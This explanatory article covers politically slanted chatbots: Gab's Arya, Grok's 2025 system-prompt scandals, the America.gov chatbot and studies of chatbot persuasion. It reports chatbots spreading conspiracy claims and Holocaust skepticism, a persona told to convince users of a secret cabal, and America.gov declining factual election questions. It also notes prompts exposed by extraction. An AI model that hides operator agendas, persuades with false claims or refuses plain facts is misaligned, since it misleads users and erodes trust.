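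The AI Act sorts systems by risk and places most chatbots in a lower category whose main duty is transparency. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This exception probably applies to Gab's chatbot because the app is called Gab AI, even though Gab's 2024 instructions told the chatbot never to mention being an AI. The Act does not require chatbots to be accurate about history. It bans deliberately deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. Someone could invoke this ban against a chatbot with concealed opinions, but the harm would be hard to prove.

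Germany has already fined Gab under a law on illegal content in social networks. In September 2021 the Federal Office of Justice in Bonn fined the company €30,000 because it had not named a contact person for questions about deleting criminal posts. Gab objected, and Torba wrote a blog post asking for financial support against the German authorities without mentioning what the fine was for.

A regulator can establish in a day that a platform has no contact person, while a case about the posts themselves might take years. Fines are hard to collect from Gab because it is based in Pennsylvania and American courts do not generally enforce foreign penalties. The Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the German law and requires foreign platforms to appoint a representative in the EU, but its fines are also hard to collect from a company with no assets there.

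Britain has no specific law against Holocaust denial, and its Online Safety Act does not yet cover most standalone chatbots. The government plans to extend the Act to them. Dukić and colleagues want it to also make companies disclose their system prompts and how they intend their chatbots to behave. Gab may respond by leaving Britain, as it did in 2025, when it blocked British visitors from its social network after demands from the regulator, Ofcom.

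## Other chatbots with built-in politics and their effect on users

The best-known chatbot to compare with Arya is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. X users tag Grok under a post to ask whether a claim is true, and it usually replies publicly in a few sentences. In 2025 its instructions led to three scandals in six months, and each time xAI or Musk disowned either the instruction or the result.

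### Grok from February to July 2025

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and had it display its reasoning, which included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. He took users' ability to read the prompt as a sign that the system was working. That judgment is generous, because one employee could apparently change Grok's answers without review.

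For several hours on 14 May, Grok answered questions about a baseball player's salary and the renaming of a streaming service by discussing an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk has promoted. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters for more than a day, then announced that someone it did not name had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May.

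The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what looked like the new instruction. It required Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, even when answering unrelated questions, to stress the need for more primary data, and to remain skeptical of mainstream accounts. Grok may have made this text up, and there are not many matching copies to support it, as there are for Arya's instructions. Grok's replies also did not fully follow it. Its reply about the baseball player called the claim "highly debated", then used "However", a word Gab had banned in Arya's instructions, to introduce the fact that South African courts had found the claim to be imagined.

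The next day, Grok gave the usual death toll for the Holocaust but added that it was skeptical of the number without primary evidence. It later blamed a "programming error" and a rogue employee, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot blames ‘programming error’ for Holocaust denial*. Grok's explanation is weak evidence, because a chatbot has no information about who edited its prompt unless somebody supplies it. But its wording about skepticism and primary evidence closely resembles the text that Tufekci obtained. An instruction about South Africa may have affected Grok's answer about the Holocaust, even though the instruction didn't mention the Holocaust. The timing doesn't fit this theory well, since the South African replies had stopped the day before.

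Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed the prompt again, this time openly. It told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, "as long as they are well substantiated". On 8 July, Grok was linking Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism and calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR reported that a user commenting under a post by Gab's Andrew Torba asked Grok which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok chose Adolf Hitler.

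xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day and stopped Grok's text replies for a time. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Users certainly did bait it, much as they had baited Microsoft's Tay, but this does not explain why the trouble started just after xAI had changed the instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, who said that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. He also pointed out that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, which contain plenty of conspiracy theories. Gab spent about 500 words on Arya and still got some mainstream answers, while xAI appears to have got far more than it wanted from a line or two.

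### Publishing the prompt

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to review changes to them, and to hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts made the July failure easier to explain. The technology site The Verge reported the new instructions on 7 July, a day before the Hitler posts, and afterwards nobody had to extract the prompt or argue about whether a screenshot was genuine. But few readers could have predicted praise of Hitler from an instruction that claims be well substantiated.

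The prompt also doesn't show what the developer does in training. In June 2025, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use to train Grok. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. If xAI had trained Grok on them, the prompt would not have shown it.

The New York Times demonstrated this method in May 2024, a month after Arya's prompt spread. Its journalists fine-tuned versions of an open model from the French company Mistral on millions of posts from Reddit and from Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. The newspaper said the resulting chatbots had "a variety of liberal and conservative viewpoints" (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2024).

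A company can also run several prompts at once. After the July scandal, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed the instructions for its optional personalities. One was a "crazy conspiracist" who spends a lot of time on 4chan, watches Infowars videos and sincerely believes what he says. The persona resembles Gab's Tay or Hitler characters more than Arya, because its manner makes it obvious what it is. Still, xAI had instructed it to keep users engaged with follow-up questions and, according to 404 Media, to convince them that a secret global cabal controls the world.

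### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about the federal government from official sources. It runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok. Within hours it had contradicted him, telling Associated Press reporters that official sources did not show fraud that changed the outcome of the 2020 election. It also attributed recent global warming largely to human greenhouse-gas emissions and cited the constitutional limit of two terms. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot then began declining "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached, while he was still speaking at the launch.

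The chatbot's refusals were inconsistent. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that it refused to answer at about 9:15 the next morning, while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared, Lotz was getting that answer too. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on the same day the chatbot rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

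Nobody has established that the White House caused the refusals, although Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story blamed it. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Axios several innocent explanations. When a question is on the border of what the model treats as "too political", chance may determine whether it answers, Gemini and Grok may handle the question differently, and the site reuses stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an AI evaluation foundation, thought chance was possible but said that the guardrails might also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party. The original answers returned on Wednesday, which suggests that any order to avoid discussing 2020 was short-lived or badly written.

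The public cannot check, because the government has not disclosed the chatbot's instructions. That is somewhat inconsistent with the administration's own order on "woke AI", which accepts disclosure of a system prompt as evidence of good faith. A refusal does less harm than Arya's false answers about the 2020 election. But a government website still misleads users when it classes an official election result as "political commentary", because that implies the count is a matter of opinion.

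### Intended and disowned politics

| Chatbot | Who set the political line | Means | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya, 2024 | Gab | System prompt, possibly with fine-tuning | Prompt extraction |
| Grok, February 2025 | One employee, according to xAI | System prompt | Users had Grok display its reasoning |
| Grok, May 2025 | An unnamed person without permission, according to xAI | System prompt | Irrelevant replies, then a company statement |
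| Grok, July 2025 | xAI | System prompt, perhaps with other changes | xAI had published the prompt |
| Grok's conspiracist persona | xAI | System prompt | Grok's website exposed it |
| New York Times chatbots, 2024 | Journalists, as an experiment | Fine-tuning | The newspaper described its method |
| America.gov, 2026 | Possibly nobody | Undisclosed | Users compared answers |

Gab is the only company here that built its main chatbot around false political claims and stood by them. xAI blamed rogue employees, but its account cannot be verified. The May change matched what Musk was posting at the time, though this doesn't prove that he ordered it. Whoever was responsible, Grok misled users in the same way as Arya when it cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll.

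The instructions differed in how long they lasted. xAI reversed its changes within days, since Musk advertises Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and each scandal embarrassed the company. According to 404 Media, the July posts also ended plans for a partnership with the US government, although Grok was running part of a government website a year later. Gab faced no such pressure from its customers, many of whom wanted what critics were complaining about. Two months after Wired exposed Arya's instructions, they still contained the five statements the magazine had printed.

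The May incident was also unusually easy to notice because the replies were so irrelevant. Platformer expected later interventions to be subtler. Arya's instructions were already subtler in one sense, because its opinion on the 2020 election would normally come up only when somebody asked about it.

### How far a conversation can shift opinions

Two large studies of political persuasion by chatbots appeared on 4 December 2025, one in *Science* and the other in *Nature*. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers told the model which side to argue. They measured the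 effect by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The average effect was 9.4 points, after conversations of about nine minutes. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point. Including more information in them helped much more, and prompting the model to use facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than simply prompting it to be as persuasive as it could.

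The chatbots' factual claims were often wrong. When the prompt asked a newer version of GPT-4o for information, fact-checks rated only 62 percent of its claims as accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt raised the estimated effect to 15.9 points, and nearly 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The errors seem to come mostly from making so many claims.

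By this standard, Gab's 2024 prompt, with its bare opinions and short answers, was poorly designed for persuasion. But a company of Gab's size could build a more persuasive chatbot. The researchers had a small open model draft a dozen replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of a much larger commercial model.

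The Nature study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in recent elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 Americans took part. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is roughly four times the effect of television advertisements in recent presidential elections. Myers and Rosenbluth reported in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that about one voter in ten in Canada and Poland switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Around a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

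Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. An AI tool did the fact-checking, so its own leanings might have contributed to the difference. The chatbots in the study had instructions to be truthful, whereas Arya's instructions contained no such rule to counteract its false positions.

Newer models may be even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than several kinds of human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions.

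All of these participants had agreed to have the conversation, and those in the Nature study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Few people who disagree with a chatbot will volunteer to argue with it for nine minutes. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist who worked on the study, said that anyone hoping to decide an election this way "still has to clear the delivery problem" (MIT Political Science, *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall*).

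### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

Most of the issues in the December studies were ordinary political disputes. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to Arya. It reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. A chatbot, instructed in its system prompt to argue as a confident expert and permitted to invent evidence, then argued for or against the theory.

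In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The two effects did not clearly differ in size on average, although large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. The ordinary GPT-4o was almost as effective and attempted to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations. A prompt alone, which may be all Gab used, was therefore enough to make a mainstream commercial model of 2024 argue for conspiracy theories.

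Participants couldn't easily tell that something was wrong. They rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that debunked it, and about equally unbiased. One participant began 49 percent sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behavior and was 99 percent sure after talking to GPT-4o. A second conversation correcting the false claims lowered this to 10 percent. Corrections also worked well on average, leaving people less convinced than they had been at the start. But these corrections came immediately after the first conversation and addressed each false claim in turn, and Arya's users get nothing similar.

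The fourth experiment compared newer models. Belief in the theory rose by 23 points with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, by 21 with Grok 4 and by 16 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, because that model argued against the theory in most conversations despite its instructions. An operator's control over a chatbot's opinions therefore depends partly on the underlying model, and Gab would presumably avoid one that behaved like GPT-5.2.

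Operators can also use a prompt to reduce, but not eliminate, a chatbot's ability to promote conspiracy theories. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting a theory fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its debunking worked about as well as before. Some effect remained because a chatbot can mislead with true statements that omit context.

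### Would Arya change its users' minds?

The researchers recruited their participants and chose the topic or the side, whereas Gab's users came to a service that already matched their views. This may have made Gab's users easier or harder to influence.

Gab's users could be easier to influence because they do not all hold every belief that Gab wrote into the prompt. Someone who came to Gab over Covid-19 vaccines may never have thought much about the Holocaust death toll and might be unsure about it. In the first experiment, when the chatbot argued for one conspiracy theory, belief also rose in others it had not discussed. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and an assistant that agrees with its users on politics probably gains some of their trust. Arya could also affect people who already believe a claim by giving them new arguments and making them more certain.

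On the other hand, a chatbot can hardly do more to persuade a person who is already sure that the 2020 election was stolen, and Costello and colleagues excluded firm believers from their experiments. They also found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Much of what Arya's instructions contain circulated on Gab for years before the chatbot existed, so its users may have heard it all from people they trust more. On this view, Gab has solved the delivery problem only by reaching an audience it hardly needed to persuade.

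The first reading seems more likely for newcomers to Gab and the second for longstanding members. In the conspiracy experiments, conservatism did not reliably affect how much people changed their beliefs, so there is no reason to expect Gab users' politics to make them especially gullible or resistant.

People who come across Arya on X are a different audience, and they could be easier to persuade if they don't know who made it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions, found that people are harder to persuade when they see a chatbot as politically biased. But a reply on X is usually one short message, and in the British experiments a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

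None of these experiments included Arya, and neither Dukić and colleagues nor Blue Square Alliance surveyed its users. Gab could measure Arya's effect on users fairly easily by giving some new users a different default character and surveying both groups a month later, though it has little reason to publish the result.
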